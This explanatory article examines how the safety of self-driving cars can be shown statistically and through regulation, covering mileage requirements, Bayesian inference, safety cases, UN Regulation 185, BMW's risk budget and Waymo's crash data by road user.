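A supporter of Waymo could reply that only the deaths its cars cause should count. By that count the company has had none, and the zero-event rule puts its rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then have to exclude fatal crashes that drivers were involved in but didn't cause. If the human rate fell to 0.7 as a result, Waymo would need 428 million miles without causing a death to show that its rate was lower. Somebody would also have to assign fault in every human crash, and a driver who is not at fault may still have been able to prevent a death.

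### Why serious injuries reached significance first

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving death or serious injury per million miles. This is about 19 times the national death rate, so the zero-event rule requires only about 14 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly twenty times that distance. It had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

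Atlanta shows the same progression on a smaller scale. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo already had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone or inflated an airbag than human drivers would have had. But human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and would have had none 30 percent of the time. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which is still too few miles to show that it has fewer serious crashes than people do.

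The published serious-injury figures include deaths, so the result counts against the idea that Waymo's cars prevent many minor injuries but cause a few more deaths. It doesn't rule out that possibility, because deaths are a small part of the serious-injury total.

### The limits of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that this kind of proof is infeasible for some systems, as did Littlewood and Strigini in a separate paper. If regulators want a system to fail less than once in a billion hours, as they do for the worst failures on an airliner, the zero-event rule requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries.

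Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50 percent chance of running for the same time again without failing. A clean record therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than itself, but a growing fleet soon drives more miles than its record covers.

Butler and Finelli argued that building two programs that check each other does not avoid the problem. If each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in ten billion hours. But in their view nobody can assume independence, since programmers may make the same mistake in both, and confirming it by testing would take as long as testing the whole system.

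Self-driving cars run into these limits when the target is ambitious. To show that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive 27 billion miles without a death. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 130 years.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

The zero-event rule ignores what engineers know about a car before it drives, but Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The analyst begins with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But deaths are too rare for the miles to correct a bad prior, so an analyst who picks a convenient one may get a reassuring answer that comes mostly from the prior.

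Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only two beliefs: a probability *θ* that the car has met an engineering goal *ε*, and a floor below which no car's death rate could fall, because a tyre, for instance, can always burst. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

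If there have been no deaths in *n* miles, that answer has a simple form. Let *p* be the human death rate.

confidence that the rate is below *p* = *θ*e^(−*εn*) ÷ [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

In effect, the formula compares two cars, one that only just meets its goal and one that is only just worse than human drivers. Each mile without a death makes it less likely that the car being tested is the second kind.

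The table applies the method to a car meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers. It sets the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, an example value from Zhao and colleagues.

| Belief beforehand that the car met its goal | Miles for 95 percent confidence, no deaths | Miles after one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 472 million | 1.9 billion |
| 50 percent | 270 million | 1.7 billion |
| 90 percent | 69 million | 1.5 billion |

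Strong evidence beforehand cuts the required distance to a quarter, as long as nobody dies. A single death raises it far above the 431 million miles that the ordinary calculation requires. Under the least favourable prior, a car that met its goal is almost perfect and a death is nearly impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. If engineers could justify a higher floor of 10⁻¹¹, about 700 million miles would be enough in the bottom row.

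The method makes the argument more transparent, but most of the reduction in test miles comes from the 90 percent confidence assumed before the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simulation, on checks of the simpler backup systems that bring a car to a safe stop, and on how often similar systems have been free of faults. Machine-learning software has little such history. A regulator who accepts 90 percent is relying more on the company's earlier work than on the road test.

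### When old miles still count

These calculations assume a constant rate, but the cars, the places they drive and the software all change. Waymo combines the miles from every version because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. More than a third of its miles up to June 2026 came in the first half of that year, so recent versions count heavily in the total.

Under the strictest rule, a regulator would reset the mileage count to zero with every update. At Waymo's pace, a version used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. That is enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, and probably its serious-injury rate too, but comparing death rates would take more than a year. No version would be in use long enough to qualify, so regulators have to count some miles driven by earlier versions.

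How many of the old version's miles should count toward the new one depends on what has changed. Zhao and colleagues note that the overall crash rate may hold steady if a simple, unchanged safety system prevents most of the crashes that new driving software would cause. They also extend their method to a car's old and new versions. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose a regulator is 95 percent sure that the old version met the target and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the regulator can be at least 85 percent sure that the new version meets the target. Without evidence about the update, more miles driven by the old version can't raise that minimum above 90 percent.

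An update may also mean that the old record understates the cars' current reliability. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and drove on into a collision. Waymo later corrected the fault in all its cars, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The crash remains in the fleet's record, although the cars should no longer make that mistake.

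Waymo's results in new cities are its best evidence that past miles help predict safety in new places. Its injury crash rate was at least 65 percent below the human benchmark in all five cities with published figures, though their street layouts differ. It would be reasonable to expect a similar rate in a sixth city with the same kind of weather, and to check after a few million miles there.

Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets but still had trouble with closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies reports that they were involved in 11 incidents in such lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision or injury, but Waymo has recalled its software over the problem.

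Snow is largely untested because none of the five cities gets much of it. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate on clear and snowy roads, and a system crashes at a fifth of that rate on clear roads. In a city where a tenth of its miles are on snow, the system would lose its whole advantage if its crash rate on snow were about eight times the human rate.

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1

The old miles can't rule this out, but a short test could. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 100,000 miles on snow without an injury crash would show that the system was not that bad. Serious weaknesses in new conditions show up quickly, so it is reasonable to ask a company for a modest number of new miles whenever conditions change, even though proof about deaths is out of reach.

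The assumption that crashes are independent is harder to check, because one software fault can affect every car at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis appeared to shut down across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to follow. For such failures, the exposure is the number of years the fleet has run, regardless of how many miles its cars have driven. Waymo has run a fully driverless service since 2020. If it has had no fleet-wide disaster in those six years, the zero-event rule shows only that such disasters happen less often than about once every two years.

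3 ÷ 6 years = 0.5 per year

### Minor crashes and near misses as substitutes

Because deaths are so rare, analysts would like to count something more common instead. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop a crash from becoming fatal. Using RAND's figures, he estimated that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

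This works only if robotaxi crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. There is reason to doubt that, because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of their injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96 percent rarer than the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes are only 48 percent rarer.

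If Waymo's fatal crashes had fallen by the same 82 percent as its injury crashes, the expected number by June 2026 would have been about 0.5; Waymo was actually in two. Two or more would happen by chance at least one time in ten, so this proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 82 percent. However, the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes suggests that Waymo's advantage grows with severity.

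Common crashes are also better evidence about other drivers than about the system. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone else ran into it in another way. Only a handful involved a possible mistake by the Waymo, and in most of those it had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. A car with a rare and deadly fault could have much the same crash record if it drove around careless people just as often.

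Companies that test with a safety driver also record disengagements, the times when the driver takes over from the system. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but should not be used to support claims about safety. A company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the testing more dangerous.

Near misses are more useful for finding a particular fault than for estimating a rate. California needed only a few incidents to show that Waymo's cars could not be trusted around closed freeway lanes, and it did not need to know the mileage between them. A long period without such incidents would have been much weaker evidence that the cars were safe, since they might not have encountered a closed lane.

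## Approving a system before it has a record

A regulator must decide whether to approve a self-driving car before the car has driven the miles that would prove it safe. Engineers call this the "approval trap". BMW faced it with its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved. In its example figures, human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries in ten million hours. By the zero-event rule, a test fleet would need to drive 20 million hours without such an injury to show that it did better. That would take a thousand cars more than two years of driving day and night, and BMW could make no important changes to the system in the meantime.

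Regulators therefore examine how a company looked for dangers, designed the car to handle them and tested the result. The company presents this work in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The new UN rules on automated driving take this approach instead of setting a single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

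### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is something that must be true for the car to be safe, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose an automated car is following another car in a traffic jam. The car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped halfway across the lane marking. If the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, it will hit the stopped vehicle. The company claims that its car will avoid the collision.

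The argument is based on the system's design. In a simplified version of BMW's system, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software for each sensor separately checks whether the lane is clear, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three detect an obstacle. A single faulty sensor therefore can't prevent a stop or cause one on a clear road.

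The company then divides the main claim into smaller ones that it can test.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor detects the vehicle in time | Recordings of real encounters, track tests | Do the recordings include trailers and overturned vans? |
| Two sensors rarely miss it together | Separate training data for each sensor, analysis of past misses | What could blind two of them at once? |
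| The brakes respond in time | Track measurements, failure rates of the parts | Did anyone test worn brakes? |
| The software follows the design | Code reviews, test results | Did one faulty tool check all three sensors' software? |

A company needs an argument like this for every serious hazard, and must also argue that it hasn't overlooked any. BMW's engineers admit that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

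The evidence a company needs also depends on the rule. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives examples from UN Regulation 157. A company can show that its car keeps the required following distance with a table of pass/fail tests. To show that the car causes no foreseeable and preventable collisions, it first has to argue which collisions are foreseeable and preventable. The car is also supposed to aim for stable motion in its lane, but the regulation provides no measure of stability, so the company can only describe how the car behaves and let the authority make spot checks.

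The company writes its own safety case and may, without being dishonest, collect mostly evidence that supports it. A good assessor therefore spends much of their time looking for what is missing, which requires almost as much expertise as building the car.

### What UN Regulation 185 requires

UN Regulation 185, which applies to Level 3 systems and above, requires a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management system by an authority. That system is how the company assigns responsibility, trains staff, tracks hazards and controls changes throughout the life of the product. Under guidance proposed in 2026, the authority would check that the company's safety policy covers its governance structure and evidence of its commitment to safety, among other things, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such an audit may expose a company that ignores its engineers' warnings. But a company with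 excellent procedures may still build a mediocre car, and the audit can't show that its engineers would have noticed a particular danger.

Much of the testing takes place in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of versions of a dangerous manoeuvre without hurting anyone. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible (UN News, 2026). It can do this by staging the same manoeuvre on a track and comparing the results. If the real car stops two metres from an obstacle and the simulated car stops five metres away, the simulation is too optimistic. Op den Camp and de Gelder also propose that companies validate their models of sensors, people and weather. These are probably harder to get right than a model of the brakes, because engineers can measure a braking distance in an afternoon but can't easily reproduce every way low sun can dazzle a camera.

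The manufacturer also tests the car on tracks, where engineers can repeat one hazard many times with small changes, and on public roads, where they may meet hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events to the authorities. The European Commission has suggested watching for warning signs as well as crashes. It tested two measures on the SHRP2 recordings of American drivers, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The better measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. This is useful for spotting a car that follows too closely, but an automated car could keep ample distance and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

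A co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation told the UN forum in March 2026 that it relies more on these procedures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Much therefore depends on the judgement of the authority that grants the approval. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise that approval, so a manufacturer could seek it from whichever authority it expected to be most lenient. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of authorities also covered countries that receive an approved car, Britain replied that they covered only the approving authority.

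Some details are unsettled. In October 2026 Britain identified requirements in the regulation that had no instructions for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. The argument about the blocked lane depends on the system having parts that engineers can examine separately. With an end-to-end system, engineers may be unable to explain why the car braked or to reproduce the mistake after a crash. Countries have set up a workshop to compare how they apply the regulation, and they plan further work on it until at least 2028.

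### What counts as unreasonable risk

All these procedures are meant to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk. Regulation 157 and the European Commission's 2022 rules both define unreasonable risk as risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues found that neither text defines risk itself. They argue that under Regulation 157 a company could make the comparison with any suitable measure of human performance, including accident statistics, broken traffic rules or changes in traffic flow. The Commission's rules do give accident statistics as an example.

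Whether a car passes can depend on the measure chosen. A car that injures half as many people as careful drivers do, but stops in the road twice as often and holds up buses and ambulances, would pass on injuries and fail on traffic flow. The vague wording lets a regulator consider both measures, but it also lets a manufacturer choose the more flattering one.

German rules are vague in another way. Nolte and colleagues point out that one provision allows a car that adds no significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic, while another calls for tests showing the car is safer than human-driven vehicles. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would satisfy the first provision but fail the second.

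Regulation 185 also compares the car with a competent and careful driver, but only as a "general concept". Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to make the comparison more exact. Expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, and researchers turn those opinions into acceptable ranges. So far the method covers only the distance that drivers keep from the car ahead on highways.

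### Britain's refusal of a numerical target

During the British government's 2025 call for evidence and related public workshops, people suggested a more definite standard. Self-driving vehicles would have to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few percent of drivers. The government rejected both options, partly because early fleets will be too small and collision figures will arrive too late for the approval decision.

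In *Automated vehicles*, the government also doubts that it could set a reliable benchmark. Risk varies between types of road, and some places record too few collisions for a useful comparison. Some police forces have had problems collecting data, which hardly affects the national trend but makes local figures unreliable. Local figures matter because a pilot in one city should be compared with human drivers in that city.

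These are good reasons not to require a crash record before authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set a numerical target afterwards. Suppose a pilot has 100 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year, or 4 million miles in total. Over that distance, human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates would have about 15 injury crashes, while cars as safe as Waymo's would have about three. Chance could hardly explain such a difference, even after a single year. The human rate in Britain is probably lower, so a pilot there would take longer to show a difference, but it would not need the hundreds of millions of miles required to compare deaths. The government must in any case report every year on whether authorised vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers, which it could hardly do without estimating how often such drivers crash.

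### The case for a number

People were asking for a measurable standard before the 2025 consultation. The 2022 joint report of the Scottish Law Commission and its English and Welsh counterpart has the heading "Standards must be measurable" in its discussion of consultation responses. Road authorities want results that experts can easily understand and that officials can explain to politicians and the public, according to Op den Camp and de Gelder, who think an estimate of the remaining risk would work because most people understand the idea of risk.

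A numerical limit would also make it easier to hold the authorities to account. Anyone could compare a car's estimated risk, such as one severe injury in ten million hours, with the limit and, later, with what happened on the road. If an authority instead approves a car for "anticipating hazards proactively", outsiders can't tell how much danger the authority has accepted, or whether it would have refused the same car two years earlier.

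The main danger is false precision. A figure of one failure in ten million hours may look like a measurement when it is the product of several guesses. Whether a figure is useful before approval therefore depends on how engineers arrive at it.

### Adding up the risk of each scenario

BMW's method divides the human injury rate by a safety factor to get a limit. The example rate is 1.5 severe or fatal injuries in ten million hours, or 150 in a billion. An illustrative safety factor of 2 gives a limit of 75 in a billion hours.

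system's rate < human rate ÷ safety factor = 150 ÷ 2 = 75 per billion hours

Engineers then list the situations in which the car could hurt someone and estimate the risk of each. For a brief event, such as another car cutting in, they multiply four numbers.

risk = how often it happens × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of injury

For a situation that lasts, such as following the car in front, engineers use the share of driving time it takes up and the system's failure rate during that time. The total across all situations must stay below the limit, and engineers repeat the calculation for deaths alone and for injuries of any severity.

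The table gives a shortened example. The numbers for the tree and the frequency and failure rate for the blocked lane are BMW's. The rest are invented to show how the sum works.

| Situation | How often | System fails | Collision if it fails | Severe or fatal injury if they collide | Injuries per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree falls just ahead of the car | 6 times in a billion hours | Always | 100% | 10% | 0.6 |
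| Vehicle partly blocks the lane | Once in 50 hours | Once in 2 million times | 100% | 30% | 3 |
| Another car cuts in abruptly | Once in 10 hours | Once in 100,000 times | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| Following the car ahead | 90% of the time | Once in a million hours | 50% | 5% | 22.5 |
| Total | | | | | 51.1 |

The total is below 75, so this system passes. But if it failed twice as often when another car cut in, the total would rise to 76.1 and the system would fail. The calculation also shows engineers where to focus. They can ignore falling trees, because never reacting to one would add almost nothing to the total. If a feature such as automatic lane changing needs a failure rate that no affordable sensor can achieve, they can leave it out. Otherwise, they have to make failures rarer.

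In BMW's example of a blocked lane, someone would die about once in 500 hours if the car never reacted to the vehicle in its way. To keep deaths from this situation to one in a billion hours, the system can fail only once in 2 million encounters.

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car meets such a vehicle once in 50 hours, so 2 million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving. Testing the sensors separately takes far fewer encounters. In another of BMW's examples, three sensors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. Engineers would need roughly 100 times as many encounters to reach that estimate by testing the whole system at once.

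For the blocked lane, a two-out-of-three vote would meet the target if each sensor missed no more than about one vehicle in 2,450.

3 × (1 ÷ 2,450)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

This result depends almost entirely on independence, which Butler and Finelli thought nobody could safely assume. Suppose the camera and the lidar both miss a certain kind of dark, low trailer, which appears in one encounter in 10,000. The system would fail about 200 times as often as the target allows, yet a test with 2,450 encounters would have a 78 percent chance of including no such trailer. BMW's engineers train each sensor's software on separate data and analyse how failures might be linked. These precautions help, but no practical test can confirm independence at the level the target requires.

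The total also omits programming errors and any hazard that nobody thought of, however dangerous. Engineers have no accepted way to measure the reliability of software, so BMW relies on stricter development rules to keep programming errors rare. The human rate comes from ordinary accident statistics, so it describes the average driver, not a careful one. A safety factor of 2 would more than cover the removal of drunk drivers, if the earlier adjustment of about a quarter is right, but it might not cover the removal of distracted drivers as well.

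An estimate like this is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a car is safe. Even so, a company can produce it before the car has any crash record, which answers Britain's objection about timing. A regulator could require the estimate at authorisation and then check parts of it against experience. If cars predicted to fail once in 100,000 cut-ins failed ten times in the first 100,000, the regulator would know that the model was wrong long before the fleet had driven enough to compare deaths. BMW's method includes this kind of monitoring, and the company can switch the system off on particular stretches of road if the risk proves higher than expected.

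### The American and Chinese systems

The United States does not approve cars in advance. Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and may then sell it. Those standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports and investigations, and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can add their own controls, such as California's permits.

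American vehicle law also refers to "unreasonable risk", but it puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Under Regulation 185, a company has to persuade an authority that its car is free from such risk before anyone may use it. In the United States, the company can put the car on the road first, and the federal regulator has to find a defect before it can force a recall. People on the street therefore bear more of the risk of a bad design, as they did when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes before the company recalled its software.

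The American system has also produced most of the evidence that self-driving cars can be safer than people. Waymo could not have driven 271 million driverless miles if it had first needed to prove its safety statistically. The British government itself cites Waymo's American results when it argues that such vehicles could improve road safety. A sensible compromise would require a safety case before a small fleet may operate, and good crash data before it may grow. California's permits come closer to this than the federal rules do.

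Federal requirements specific to automated driving could still come. The global template adopted alongside Regulation 185 would require a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after release. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries are expected to begin bringing such a template into their own rules, but may give notice that they can't. NHTSA has the power to set binding vehicle standards without waiting for Congress. For now it is updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, work zones and driverless deployment. It opened a year-long comment period on 31 July 2026, so even this guidance is unlikely to be complete before the second half of 2027.

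China is writing more detailed rules. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that they build on the draft global template and add provisions to fit China's regulatory system. China belongs to the agreement behind the template but not to the one under which countries recognise each other's approvals. A manufacturer with a Regulation 185 approval could probably reuse much of its safety case in China but would still need Chinese permission to put the car on the road.

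## Harms that an average can hide

A fleet's crash rate combines all kinds of victims and mistakes, so it can fall while one group of people becomes less safe, or while the cars keep doing something a human driver would lose their licence for.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a self-driving car should cause less total harm than human drivers do, but deny that this is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They don't expect either outcome, but use the examples to argue that it also matters who gets hurt and how, which a total doesn't show.

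### What total harm leaves out

Risk transfer occurs when total harm falls but harm to some group rises. It could happen if a car protected its passengers very well but recognised pedestrians poorly. The passengers would get most of the benefit, while pedestrians, who never chose the ride, would bear the new risk. Koopman and Widen are especially concerned about road workers, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. They cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which holds that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

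Harm can also concentrate in one kind of situation. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls these "risk hot spots" and gives flooded roads, closed construction areas and emergency scenes as examples. A hot spot may add few crashes to the total, but it usually has a specific cause that the maker could fix. Koopman notes that the industry already reasons this way about human drivers when it boasts that computers don't drive drunk.

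A good average can also hide negligence, which means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape guilt by pointing to forty years of perfect driving. In Koopman and Widen's words, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want makers to be held responsible for a computer's negligent driving, just as people are for their own.

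An average can also hide poor automated driving when the car has good safety equipment. Suppose a new self-driving car with automatic emergency braking crashes 10 percent less often than the average car, and most cars lack that feature. The same car might crash even less with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. It is unlikely to explain Waymo's results, since the company's insurance study with Swiss Re also found a large advantage over people driving recent cars.

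### Judging each crash separately

Koopman and Widen proposed an additional test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). When an automated vehicle causes a crash, a court would ask whether it reduced the danger as well as an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have. If it did worse, the maker would be liable, however safe the fleet is on average. Otherwise, the maker would not be liable for how the vehicle drove.

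Britain and the UN use a similar imaginary driver to decide whether to approve a system, but Koopman and Widen apply theirs to crashes that have happened. Their test can therefore be used from the first crash, years before a fleet has a meaningful death rate, and it gives the maker a reason to keep fixing individual faults.

A crash can be avoidable even when someone else is mostly to blame. Koopman and Widen describe a case based on a real robotaxi crash. The robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car because its software predicted that the car, which was in a turn-only lane, would turn. The car went straight, and the robotaxi stopped in front of it. The company blamed the other driver, but a patient driver would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to have a better record than human drivers on all crashes, as well as on those it causes,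 so that companies can't leave out cases like this.

Hindsight makes many crashes look avoidable, and the test's result can depend on a few tenths of a second in the imaginary driver's reaction time, as it did when a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica. The test also doesn't count the crashes a car prevented, so a maker could face a lawsuit over every remaining death even after preventing ten times as many.

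### A fleet that is safer for everyone except cyclists

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, including 10 cyclists, and a driverless fleet that did all the driving would kill 50, including 20 cyclists. The fleet would easily meet a target for total deaths, but it would fail a rule against transferring risk from one group to another, because cyclist deaths would double.

The reasonable-driver test depends on how the cyclists died. If the cars turned across cycle lanes without detecting the cyclists in them, the maker is liable, because a reasonable driver would have looked. An investigator could find this fault after a single death, but finding it from statistics would take longer. A fleet a tenth of the size would kill an average of two cyclists a year where human drivers would kill one, and even at the human rate, two or more deaths would happen by chance in about a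 quarter of years.

But suppose the route planner sends the cars down narrow streets that are popular with cyclists, and each cyclist killed swerves out too suddenly for any driver to react. The maker would pass the reasonable-driver test for every death. Only a count of deaths by type of road user would reveal the problem, so a regulator needs both the test and the count.

Neither test shows what to do about the fleet. Banning it would save ten cyclists a year but lead to 60 more deaths among other people. A regulator could instead check where the cyclists die. Suppose 15 of the 20 cyclist deaths happen on streets with cycle lanes, where the fleet also kills three other people. Human drivers would kill four cyclists and ten other people on those streets.

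| Who drives | Cyclists killed | Others killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| The fleet everywhere | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| People on streets with cycle lanes, the fleet elsewhere | 9 | 37 | 46 |

The fleet was safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous on those streets. Keeping it off them saves four more lives than letting it drive everywhere, and makes cyclists slightly safer than they were with human drivers.

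Real faults may not be confined to one area. If the cyclists' deaths were spread evenly across the region, the regulator would have to choose between protecting cyclists and protecting everyone else until the maker fixed the problem. A ban that led to 50 more deaths a year would be hard to defend, but so would letting the maker delay the fix.

### Waymo's results by road user and crash type

Waymo breaks down its injury crashes up to June 2026 in enough detail to check for risk transfer among large groups. The intervals below use the same Poisson method as those for its overall results.

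| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63% to 92%) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69% to 91%) |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% (90% to almost 100%) |
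| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37% to 73%) |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) |

Waymo's cars have made the streets safer for people outside them as well as for passengers. The improvement for pedestrians is larger than the 82 percent average, and the improvement for cyclists and motorcyclists is at least about as large as the average. Even the low end of each group's interval is a large improvement.

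Smaller groups could still be worse off. Suppose wheelchair users accounted for two of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo could have had four crashes with wheelchair users, twice as many, and still had only seven pedestrian crashes in total. The figures also exclude freeways, so they don't cover the risk to people who repair them.

The weak result for front-to-rear crashes looks like a hot spot of the kind Koopman and Widen warn about, where a car brakes for no visible reason and is hit from behind, and the driver behind gets the blame. But the human benchmark counts both cars in a collision between two human drivers, so the driver should have been hit from behind in about half of the 169 crashes and have run into someone in the rest.

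169 ÷ 2 ≈ 85

If other drivers ran into the Waymo in nearly all of its 88 crashes, then Waymo's cars get hit from behind about as often as cars driven by people, and almost never hit the car in front. In that case, there is no sign that strange braking has made being hit from behind more common, though Waymo's quick reactions haven't made it rarer either.

The published figures omit test drivers, some of whom have been hurt by hard braking. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries in 2025 among Waymo and Zoox test drivers, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

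### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. If one person misreads a flooded road, we learn little about what the next driver will do. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them. Engineers call this a correlated or common-cause failure.

Suppose a bad update gives each car a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious crash per day. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars would have four or five serious crashes on the first day, more than the three in its published record. If Waymo first gave the update to 100 cars, it would expect one serious crash in ten days. The smaller release would hurt far fewer people, but Waymo might need more than a week to notice the problem.

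For example, American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but a software fault in 2025 made some Waymo cars stop and then drive on. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, so they drove on. All 3,067 cars had the fault, and police issued 12 citations for it in seven weeks. No car hit anyone, but in one case the Austin school district said that a student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025).

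When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, it knew the details of one incident. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that there had probably been others. That inference would make little sense about a human driver.

It is hard to say how bad 12 citations are, partly because one can think of the fleet as a single driver or as thousands. A person who illegally passed 12 school buses in seven weeks would probably lose their licence. But the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation, and someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need more than a century to cover 1.2 million miles. Police also catch only some offences, so the fleet may have committed more than 12.

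People pass school buses too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Four human drivers went past. The Waymo prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered no, and the Waymo drove on, followed by a fifth human driver. The Waymo did fairly well compared with the traffic around it, but it and all five human drivers fell short of the standard of a reasonable driver. Waymo considered how often people pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, and still went ahead with it.

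A "recall" of this kind is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars. Because the cars share software, a fix reaches the whole fleet within days, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo installed its school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. But a fix can also fail across the whole fleet at once. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after the update, and NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether it had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

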